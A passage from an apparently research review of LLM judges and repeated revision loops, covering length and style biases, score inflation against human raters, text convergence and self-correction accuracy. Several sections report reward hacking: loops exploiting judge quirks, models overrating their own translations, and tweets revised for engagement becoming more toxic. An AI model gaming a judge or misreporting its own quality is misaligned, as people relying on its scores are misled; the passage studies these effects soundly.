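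Their correction starts by fitting an equation to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model + length + instruction

The model term is the model's overall advantage over the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for the model doing relatively better or worse on harder instructions. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

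With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and one based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the correction leaves every other bias in place. Someone can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that the equation attributes their losses to brevity. These doctored answers won 3.7% of comparisons before the correction and 25.9% after. A safeguard lowered that to 12.2%.

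A judge's verdicts also may not reveal whether it is rewarding quality or length. If a judge prefers a long answer to a short one by one unit of log-odds, the long answer may be one unit better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may give a one-unit bonus for length. Xu and colleagues prove that if every answer has its own unknown quality, both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, however many comparisons the judge makes.

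AlpacaEval's length correction avoids this by giving each model one overall quality score, adjusted only for the instruction's difficulty. But if a model's longer answers are in fact better than its shorter ones, the length term includes some of that quality, and the correction removes it.

Whether correcting a judge's bias helps depends on the task. Xu and colleagues tested a correction on comparisons that included bad answers with superficial appeal. When they used human labels to fit the correction, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the right verdicts rose from 58% to 86% on one subset. On news summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, correcting for length without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. The rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* have the advantage of showing the judge the same content at two lengths, which separates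 quality from length bias.

### Human voters

Human judges have tastes too. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when their information is no better.

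Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured such effects in about 127,000 of the site's French-language votes, controlling for which models wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, each of these leads would raise the chance of winning from 50% to between 52% and 54%.

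Such small advantages add up because models have consistent habits. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had earlier made a similar adjustment to the votes on a larger, mostly English-language site. Length had the strongest effect of the style features there, and the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models.

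Neither adjustment shows that the voters were wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with outside benchmarks and found that the adjusted rankings measured capability no better than the unadjusted ones.

### When most readers share the taste

The reward models' preference for lists is arguably part of quality, because most readers share it. That reasoning doesn't apply to jargon or vagueness, which the reward models chose far more often than people did.

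The defence is also weaker when the reader needs something that is hard to check by reading. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. An answer that gives the wrong dose is bad no matter how many readers prefer it.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, collected in 2023, and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Even a judge that matched the average reader perfectly would therefore push a revision loop toward answers that are too long for some people and too short for others.

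### From an audit to a loop

A revision loop can exploit a judge's bias only if the writing model makes changes that the bias favors. An audit doesn't show which changes the model will make, because researchers write both of the answers the judge compares. So even with a complete list of a judge's biases, we couldn't predict which ones a loop will exploit.

The strongest bias that an audit finds in a judge may do little harm when a model revises its answer repeatedly. The model can turn an answer into a list only once, but it can add more detail in every round, so a weaker preference for detail could do more harm in the end. Most audits test a single step, and a judge that raises the score for one extra paragraph may not do so for a tenth. Audits also test only features that someone has already thought of, whereas repeated revision can raise the score through any feature that the edits change.

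## Rewriting experiments checked by outside raters

To find out which of a judge's biases a loop exploits, researchers have to run the loop and have outsiders rate the results. Pan and colleagues did this with college application essays, and were the first to show a judge's scores diverging from human raters' scores when both used the same rubric. Their models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now obsolete, but hardly any later experiment has checked a loop as thoroughly.

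### The essay experiment

The experiment began with 23 personal essays by real applicants. The same language model played author and judge, under different instructions. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the judge graded the new version. After five rounds there were six versions of each essay, counting the original.

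The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. Running all four combinations on 23 essays gave 92 runs per model. The 23 annotators then graded every version blind.

With GPT-3.5, people and the judge gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ratings and levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were again higher than the human ratings, especially in the middle rounds, but the human ratings were rising by the end. So GPT-4's revision loop improved the essays, though by less than its own scores implied.

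For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only criterion on which the judge's scores and the human ratings both kept rising. On the other three, the human ratings either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. This would make sense if the model can identify correct punctuation but is less accurate at judging whether a personal essay is deep or vivid.

Pan and colleagues count any significant gap between the judge's scores and human ratings as reward hacking, including when revision is still improving the text. Overoptimisation is a narrower failure, and the only evidence for it here comes from the late GPT-3.5 drafts. Even in those drafts, the judge's scores had mostly stopped rising by the time the human ratings fell.

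In one published run, a student's essay describes learning to lead a choral speaking team and ends with a joke about the team finishing in the top three. The judge asked for deeper reflection on the broader implications. The author added two sentences after the joke, saying that the experience had shaped the student's leadership style and fostered "an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge then raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered depth from 9 to 8 and details from 9 to 7.

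### The judge's view of the history

Pan and colleagues also used a second judge, which graded each essay without seeing the conversation history and had no influence on the rewriting. With GPT-3.5, this judge's grades stayed close to the human ratings, while the in-loop judge's grades rose above them. If GPT-3.5 simply gave higher grades to the kind of prose the loop produced, the second judge's grades should have risen too.

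When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three rounds of history than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the unequal combinations contained more of it than the equal one-round combination. But each combination had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap may have remained in the unequal ones.

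Their explanation is that a shared conversation makes the author and judge more alike. As the conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles take up a smaller part of the prompt, and both start to misread the rubric in the same way. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

The result complicates the claim that a loop converges on the quirks of a fixed judge. The judge was fixed, yet its bias could grow even when the text did not change. Part of GPT-3.5's failure therefore came from the shared history rather than a stable preference for certain essays.

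That doesn't show that a history-free judge would be safe, because it graded only drafts that the author had written for the other judge. If the author had revised repeatedly to raise the history-free score, it might have found quirks that these drafts didn't exploit.

Seeing a text's revision history can also lower a judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave the same text a lower score with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points. In a smaller test, telling the judge to disregard the note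 didn't reduce the effect.

A judge like that would reject good revisions because the bad ones were still in its history. In the essay loop, the history contained the judge's own advice and drafts that followed that advice, which may be why the history raised scores instead. Showing the judge each draft on its own avoids both problems.

A judge may also score a revision higher because it is presented as a revision. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing market research reports, tests this by having a model compare two versions of a report without being told which came first. The model consistently chose the later one, so presentation can't be the whole explanation there, but a model may prefer later versions for reasons that readers don't share.

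### Ten rounds of self-scored translation

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that models' scores for their own translations became more inflated with repeated revision. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then listed the errors in their translations and revised them for up to ten rounds. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The model was given only its latest translation or feedback, not the history of earlier rounds, and kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score.

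Most of the comparisons used an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation instead of human ratings. By that measure, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't improve over ten rounds, although the scores they gave themselves kept rising. One graduate student also graded 50 Yoruba translations from the start and end of the loop for each of three models, and found no measurable improvement. Compared with the student's grades, GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. The gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

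One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 wrote instead that rats had developed diabetes, and both the human grader and GPT-4 scored this −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 called the rats "non-diabetic" but still wrote that they had developed diabetes. The human grader again gave the sentence −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

Some of the growth in overrating may come from the rule for keeping revisions. Suppose ten revisions are all as good as the first translation, and the judge's scores vary at random. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will end with a score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, even if quality hasn't changed and the judge has no bias toward particular wording. Scoring the final translations again would remove this effect.

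Another of their tests had no such rule. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased another system's translations and overrated the paraphrases more than the originals, mainly because the paraphrases were worse and their scores didn't reflect that. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the models' own style, but poor knowledge of Yoruba would explain it at least as well.

Better feedback did help. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's self-criticism with feedback from a system that could see the reference translation. The system reported the location, type and severity of each error, but didn't supply corrections. All three models then improved steadily by the automatic measure. Once told where the mistake was, GPT-4 was able to fix its sentence about the mice, which went from −11 to −1 on the human scale in two revisions.

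The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand with self-criticism, according to a separate automatic measure, so a reader who didn't know Yoruba might well have thought the revisions were improving the translations.

It is unclear how far the result applies to current models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 newer models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own output. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models that revised text to meet instructions a program could check. Neither study measured how self-preference changes over ten rounds of essay-like revision.

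### Engaging tweets

Repeated revision can also meet the judge's criterion exactly and still make the text worse. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. The experiment used simulated humans instead of real readers.

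As with the sycophantic advice, whether quality fell depends on whether the loop was meant to produce engaging tweets or tweets fit to publish. Either way, the judge may have rated engagement accurately, so auditing it for quirks such as a bias toward length wouldn't have predicted the problem. Raters asked only "how engaging is this?" would also have missed it.

### A plateau on the judge's own scale

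Many reports on revision loops give only the scores from the loop's own judge, which typically rise quickly and then level off. In *HLER* (2026), a system for writing economics papers, the built-in reviewer gave first drafts an average of 4.8 out of 10, once-revised drafts 5.9 and final drafts 6.3. Scores may level off because the paper has no fixable faults left, or because the reviewer doesn't detect the ones that remain.

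*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example because it reports both a plateau and outside ratings. Its loop revises a model's replies in simulated counselling conversations. The judge sends back replies that are, for example, too directive. Its rubric was developed by clinicians for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change.

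Before any extra rounds of revision, 69.0% of conversations met a quality threshold on the judge's scale. After four rounds, 87.8% did. But only the failing conversations went on to another round, and one that had passed stayed passed, so the rate could only go up. To see how little this shape proves, imagine a judge that ignores the text and passes a random quarter of the remaining conversations each time:

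| Round | Pass rate with the actual judge | Pass rate with the imaginary random judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 90.2% |

The actual judge is much better than random, and its scores correlated well with a clinician's on most of the rubric. But the pass rates alone don't show whether conversations improved or only had another chance to pass.

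Sixty outside mental health professionals scored replies higher on average after a single revision, rating one reply at a time on five-point scales. The average safety score rose from 4.03 to 4.43 and actionability from 2.92 to 3.43, with smaller gains in empathy and readability. A clinician on the research team compared 48 pairs and judged 30 revisions better, 8 about the same and 10 worse.

In some of the worse ones, the loop had replaced open questions with supportive statements, which gave clients fewer chances to talk about their own motives. The rubric treats a higher ratio of reflective statements to questions as better. That ratio averaged 0.88 in good sessions with human counsellors and 0.37 in bad ones. In conversations with GPT-6 Sol, the judge's supervision raised it from 1.19 to 5.62. A higher ratio distinguishes good counsellors from bad ones within the human range, but 5.62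 is more than six times the good counsellors' average.

The professionals only compared original replies with revised ones, so their ratings don't show whether the later rounds helped. The researchers, who also designed the judge, inspected the revisions themselves and thought the later rounds added little. They found that the first revision usually fixed clear faults, while later ones made the phrasing more generic. The judge's pass rate still rose by another 10.6 percentage points after the first round.

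### Experiments with newer models

No published experiment seems to have repeated the essay study with 2025 or 2026 models and human ratings after every round. Some recent experiments have many rounds but use models as the outside raters, and others have human raters but compare only the first and last drafts.

The best-controlled of these experiments is in an appendix to Zhang and Yang (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They took 40 machine-learning research proposals through six rounds of revision. The reviser and the judge came from different model families, and the judge saw no history. For 20 of the proposals, they also ran a comparison in which the reviser made general improvements without the judge's feedback. The judge then scored the final drafts again, to remove any lucky scores, and a model from another family also rated them.

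The proposals improved by 0.30 standard deviations on the judge's fresh scores, and none of that gain came from lucky scores. If the loop had been exploiting the judge's quirks, the gain should have been smaller when the outside model scored the proposals. Zhang and Yang found no sign of this, and their data rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, though a smaller one remains possible.

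This is decent evidence that six rounds with a history-free judge needn't end in reward hacking. But it gives little evidence that the judge's feedback helped. On the outside model's ratings, revision with that feedback beat general revision by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Models from different families also share some biases, such as the preference for jargon that audits have found, so a bias common to both judges would have looked like real improvement.

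*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has the same limitation, because its independent grader was also a model. One round of a judge's feedback raised that grader's scores for medical answers in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and the better of the two judges produced larger gains.

Human raters have mostly preferred text revised in short loops. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three annotators compared the first and final drafts of 40 stories that Google's Gemma 3 27B had revised in response to feedback, without knowing which was which. They preferred the final draft in 29, 23 and 25 cases, or 64% overall. Only the first annotator's preference is clearly stronger than chance.

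*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) reports that people could reliably see the improvement in counter-narratives, which are replies to hateful messages. This was the second human check. The first compared people's choices with the judge's scores on 360 pairs, and the researchers then added instructions about grammar, plausibility and natural social-media language. The final result therefore applies to a loop that people had already corrected once, and provides little evidence about how the original would have performed.

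The most ambitious human check is in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a conference where one model wrote papers and another reviewed them alongside 100 real submissions. The later version uses GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. Papers that scored below 6 out of 10 went back for revision, for up to six rounds. Human annotators agreed that the revisions had improved the papers, especially the weaker ones.

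However, the annotators disagreed with the reviewer about which papers were good. GPT-5.5 scored model-written papers higher than human papers on the same topics, while people showed no such preference. It also kept rejecting human papers about risks, fairness and other limitations of AI, even after several revisions, though the annotators considered those papers valuable. So the loop could improve an individual paper while its judge remained wrong about the value of the subject, and satisfying that judge might eventually have required changing the subject.

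People may also rate some kinds of edits differently than judges do. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) examined documents that GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude had revised repeatedly. Larger insertions were associated with lower user ratings, and larger deletions with higher ones. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from judges that reward extra length. Perceived quality rose most steadily for GPT-4o, which added little text and stayed close to the original.

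A revision can make good work worse even when human critics replace the model judge. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) collected finance professionals' comments on company briefings and had a model revise the briefings once. In a blind test, though, 100 other professionals rated the revisions higher on average than the originals, at 7.33 out of 10 compared with 6.87. A second method, which gave the model only the experts' votes for the best of three briefings, did about as well, at 7.29.

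The changes varied widely around these averages. The weakest briefings gained up to 4 points, those rated around 7 or 8 hardly changed, and the few rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Some of this is regression to the mean, since a briefing whose first rating was high by luck will tend to score lower after any revision. But Ling and colleagues also found that unnecessary restructuring had made some strong briefings less specific. The original was the best of the three versions on 18 of the 50 questions. A loop that keeps revising good drafts risks making them worse in every round, unless its judge can recognise when to keep the old version.

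## Where the text settles when a model keeps rewriting it

Models eventually stop making large changes to a text, even when no judge tells them it is good enough. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. In every round, the model received the paper's title and the latest abstract, and was told to make the abstract clearer, more coherent, more concise and better as scientific writing without changing its meaning. Nobody scored or criticised the drafts between rounds, so the texts settled on whatever the reviser preferred.

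In the results below, "settled approximately" means that edits to an abstract stayed under 2% for two revisions in a row. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and at the default temperature, which adds some randomness.

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts that settled approximately | 100% | 100% |
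| Average rounds until they did | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 100% | 94% |
| Average rounds until they did | 2.60 | 4.66 |
| Abstracts that the tenth revision left unchanged | 92% | 56% |

At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged from at least one revision, but the tenth revision still altered four of the 50. So one unchanged revision doesn't prove that a text has reached a fixed point, since commercial models can give slightly different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Fifteen abstracts from 2020, before language models were common writing tools, settled almost as quickly.

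### How fast the edits shrink

At the default temperature, a simple curve describes the average edit:

Δₜ ≈ Ae^(−kt) + c

Here Δₜ is the edit distance, and t numbers the revisions, starting at 0. The fitted values are A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070.

- c is the floor. However long the process runs, each revision still changes about 0.7% of the text.
- A is the amount by which the first edit exceeds that floor, so the first revision changes A + c, or about 6.6%.
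- k sets how quickly the excess disappears. Each round leaves e^(−0.923) of it, or about 40%.

The curve gives edits of 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6%, 1.1% and 0.8% in the first five rounds. In a 1,500-character abstract, that would be about 98 characters in the first round and 13 in the fifth.

The fit is close (R² = 0.990), but it uses three parameters to describe ten averages, and individual abstracts may have behaved quite differently from the smooth average. The actual edits in the tenth round averaged 0.55%, below the supposed floor, so they may still have been shrinking.

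The text probably settled as fast as it did partly because the prompt included instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid swapping synonyms.

### Did the abstracts improve?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the abstracts improved as they converged. Their evidence comes from a single judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts. It preferred the tenth every time. On five-point scales, conciseness went from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0, clarity from 4.0 to 4.7 to 5.0, and scientific style from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. The judge found no loss of meaning.

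But the prompt had asked for these qualities, so the scores show only that GPT-5.5 followed its instructions as another model understands them. No human rated the shorter abstracts, so the scores don't show whether researchers would find them more useful.

The timing of the gains is also odd. Conciseness and style improved more over the nine later revisions than in the first, although the abstracts had typically settled within a round or two. Perhaps a few small edits made a big difference, but a judge that compares three versions side by side may spread out its scores to match its ranking. Scoring each version separately would help distinguish these explanations.

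Ten abstracts and one model judge aren't much evidence for the conclusion, but it could still be right, since people have mostly preferred text revised in short loops.

### Cycles and endless rewording

With a different instruction, a text may never settle on one version. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The paraphrases fell into a two-step cycle, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called the filibuster a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again. The cycles persisted when the researchers alternated between models or prompts, and also appeared when they asked models to polish a text.

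Their measure of cycling is one minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart. Polishing scored 0.86, but a text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high score could mean either a cycle or a fixed point. Their pairwise comparisons of all versions do show the alternation.

Rewording can also go on for hundreds of rounds. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences 500 times each, with some randomness in its word choice. Depending on the sentences' source, 66–76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds. Without the randomness, chains soon began to repeat. One small model switched back and forth between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

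These results are compatible. Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which removes much of the randomness, and measured resemblance. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by a single character, so a chain could keep producing "new" sentences that were slight variations on a few phrasings. Both studies also used older models than GPT-5.5, and a paraphrasing task requires a change every time, while Wu and colleagues' prompt let the model leave the text alone.

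### Does the starting point matter?

If the resting place depended only on the model and its instructions, different drafts would end up alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, offer a way to measure this. They ran chains of 50 rewrites and fitted a line that predicts some property of the last text, such as its length, from the same property of the first:

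final = I + s × initial

If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value, and the closer s is to 1, the more the end depends on the start. Suppose a 100-word text ends up at 180 words and a 300-word text at 220. Then s is 0.2 and I is 160. A 200-word text would keep its length, and shorter or longer texts would move toward 200 words. In the experiments, which used models from 2024 and earlier, the pull was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

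Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, varied the starting point. GPT-5.1 rewrote 230 pieces of Java code for readability, starting from three versions of each: the original, one with meaningless names and comments, and one with no comments. It rewrote each version five times in a row, and the edits shrank as usual. For the version with meaningless names and comments, the first rewrite left 31% of lines unchanged and the fifth left 90%.

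Peitek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has an internal idea of optimally readable code. All three versions ended up with similar numbers of methods and lines of code. But the similarity between the original and meaningless versions rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87, and the similarity between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 to 0.87. The model seems to have pulled all three toward one general style, but many details still depended on the starting version.

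### A common direction

Prose also shows this pull toward one style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then used a program that maps each text to a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together.

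The students' revisions changed their essays slightly and in varied directions. The models changed them more, and mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a scale from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1 (no words in common), the students' revisions typically differed from their drafts by 0.2–0.3, while general revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%.

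*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested stronger models on more personal texts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person stories under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. When the prompt asked for an improved story, all three models shifted each of the 13 measured style features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%.

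The study measures these shifts using Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The average d across the 13 features was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking for a "rewrite" instead of an improvement made little difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76.

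Both studies cover only one revision, so they can't show where the style would settle. They do show which way a text moves first, and in Wu and colleagues' runs the first edit was the largest.

The rewritten stories were also more predictable to GPT-2, an early language model. Awuni and colleagues' work suggests that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, so a judge in a revision loop might score this change as an improvement.

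### Less variety or worse writing?

Stories can all change in the same direction without becoming more alike. If every story gained five commas, for example, the stories would differ from one another as much as before. Claude's rewriting did make the stories more alike, but only modestly, reducing their average distance from the centre of the group by 9%.

Van Nuenen also matched each rewrite to the original with the closest style. This found the right story for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. These rates could be low even without any loss of variety. If every rewrite moves far in the same direction, the closest original may be someone else's story already written in that style.

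Loss of variety is a problem across a collection of texts, so a judge that scores one text at a time can't detect it. The writers may not mind it either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, to sound like themselves. The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing, and they varied less from person to person. Yet the participants considered them just as representative of their personal style.

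Other edits damage a single text. One student in Abdulhai and colleagues' data argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it reversed the student's reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new reason does not support.

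### Stopping when the edits get small

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the edits stay below a threshold for consecutive rounds. On their fitted curve, the third and fourth revisions are the first two in a row under 2%, so this rule would save six of the ten rounds. But the rule would fail if the model kept alternating between two wordings. Switching between "begin" and "start" in the sentence about the prologue changes 5 of its 25 characters, or 20%, in every round, although the model writes nothing new. Comparing each draft with the one from two rounds earlier would detect this.

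When a model's edits become small, the process has settled, but the result may still be bad. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs, and ran hidden tests on every version. Some programs settled on a version that failed the tests. Others alternated between a version that passed and one that failed, so whether the user got a working program depended on which round was the last.

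The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, as the tablet-dose example showed. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models 20 editing tasks in a row, in pairs that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging it again. The best models of early 2026 corrupted about 25% of the content on average, through a few severe errors. That rate doesn't carry over to polishing, which involves much less rearrangement. But the general-purpose similarity measures the researchers tested captured at most a quarter of the variation in their own measure of damage, which they tailored to each type of document.

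In some tasks, quality changes long before or long after the text settles. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, asked four models to improve their work over 12 rounds. On coding tasks, the meaning of the drafts changed little, but the share that passed the tests often fell to nearly zero by the fourth round, from as high as 90% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw only their latest draft and not the original task, which may explain much of the decline. On maths problems, asking for more detail at each step still improved results in the late rounds. A rule that stops revision when the edits shrink would have stopped the coding runs too late, and might have stopped the maths runs before they improved.

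## Revision when the right answer is known

In maths and programming, researchers can measure quality without a judge after every round of revision. The change in accuracy depends on how often the model fixes a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right one with a wrong one.

### A two-rate model

Suppose that each round fixes a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share h of the right ones. If a share a of the answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

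a′ = (1 − h)a + r(1 − a)

Accuracy stops changing when the round breaks as many answers as it fixes, so that ha = r(1 − a). Solving for a gives the resting accuracy:

a∗ = r/(r + h)

Subtracting a∗ from both sides of the first equation shows how quickly accuracy gets there:

a′ − a∗ = (1 − r − h)(a − a∗)

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − r − h. With r = 0.2 and h = 0.05, accuracy settles at 80%, and the gap shrinks by a quarter per round:

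| Round | Accuracy, starting at 60% | Accuracy, starting at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

The model is equally good at revising in both columns. But at 90% accuracy, it has many right answers that revision can make wrong and few wrong ones to fix, so revision lowers its accuracy.

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, the next round of revision makes four of them wrong and corrects four of the other 20.

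A round of revision raises accuracy only if r, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is greater than h × a/(1 − a), where h is the share of right answers it breaks and a is the accuracy before revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement is much harder to meet when the model is already accurate. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers becomes less accurate even if it fixes every wrong one.

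*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), a well-known early warning about self-correction, tested revision on answers that were already 95.5% accurate. Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 grade-school maths problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. As Reitich notes, GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix. It must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and may have changed as many as 17. When the researchers had it revise only the wrong answers, it fixed four of the nine.

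### Are the rates constant?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model on eight language models and eight sets of questions, including maths, coding and general knowledge. They asked each question again with only the latest answer in the prompt. They estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. With Llama 3 8B, they also replaced the initial answers so that anywhere from 0% to 100% were right, and accuracy converged to the same value each time.

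Other experiments fit less well. In Lee and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 changed about 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones in its first revision and 43% in its second. A forecast based on the first revision would have missed most of these errors.

The rates can also depend on whether the program was correct at the start. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured them while models looked for bugs without seeing test results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed one supposed bug at a time in programs that started out correct, it repaired 6% of the faulty versions and broke 29% of the working ones per round. By the formula, accuracy would settle at about 17%. For programs that started out wrong, the rates were 2% and 26%, which gives about 8%. This may be because a model can repair a program it has just broken by undoing its last edit, whereas an original bug is harder to find.

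Making a model more cautious doesn't necessarily help. Halving both r and h leaves r/(r + h) the same, so accuracy reaches the same level more slowly. Wang-Lin and colleagues produced an extreme case by suppressing an internal signal that a small Qwen model uses when it classifies code as buggy. The model stopped editing, so it kept every correct program intact and repaired none of the others.

### Rereading an answer without new information

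A model that rereads its own answer gets no new information about the question. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested whether rereading helps anyway, and gave people the same task.

Each of the study's 709 maths questions came with a selected answer, sometimes a wrong one, and four lines of reasoning. People and models had to pick the reasoning that led to that answer. In a second pass, they saw an earlier response and could keep or change it. The people, who were not experts, improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at almost the same accuracy, 82.9%, and fell to 81.5%. The other four models in the main experiment changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. Two newer models also failed to improve, and one of them, GPT-5.2, fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

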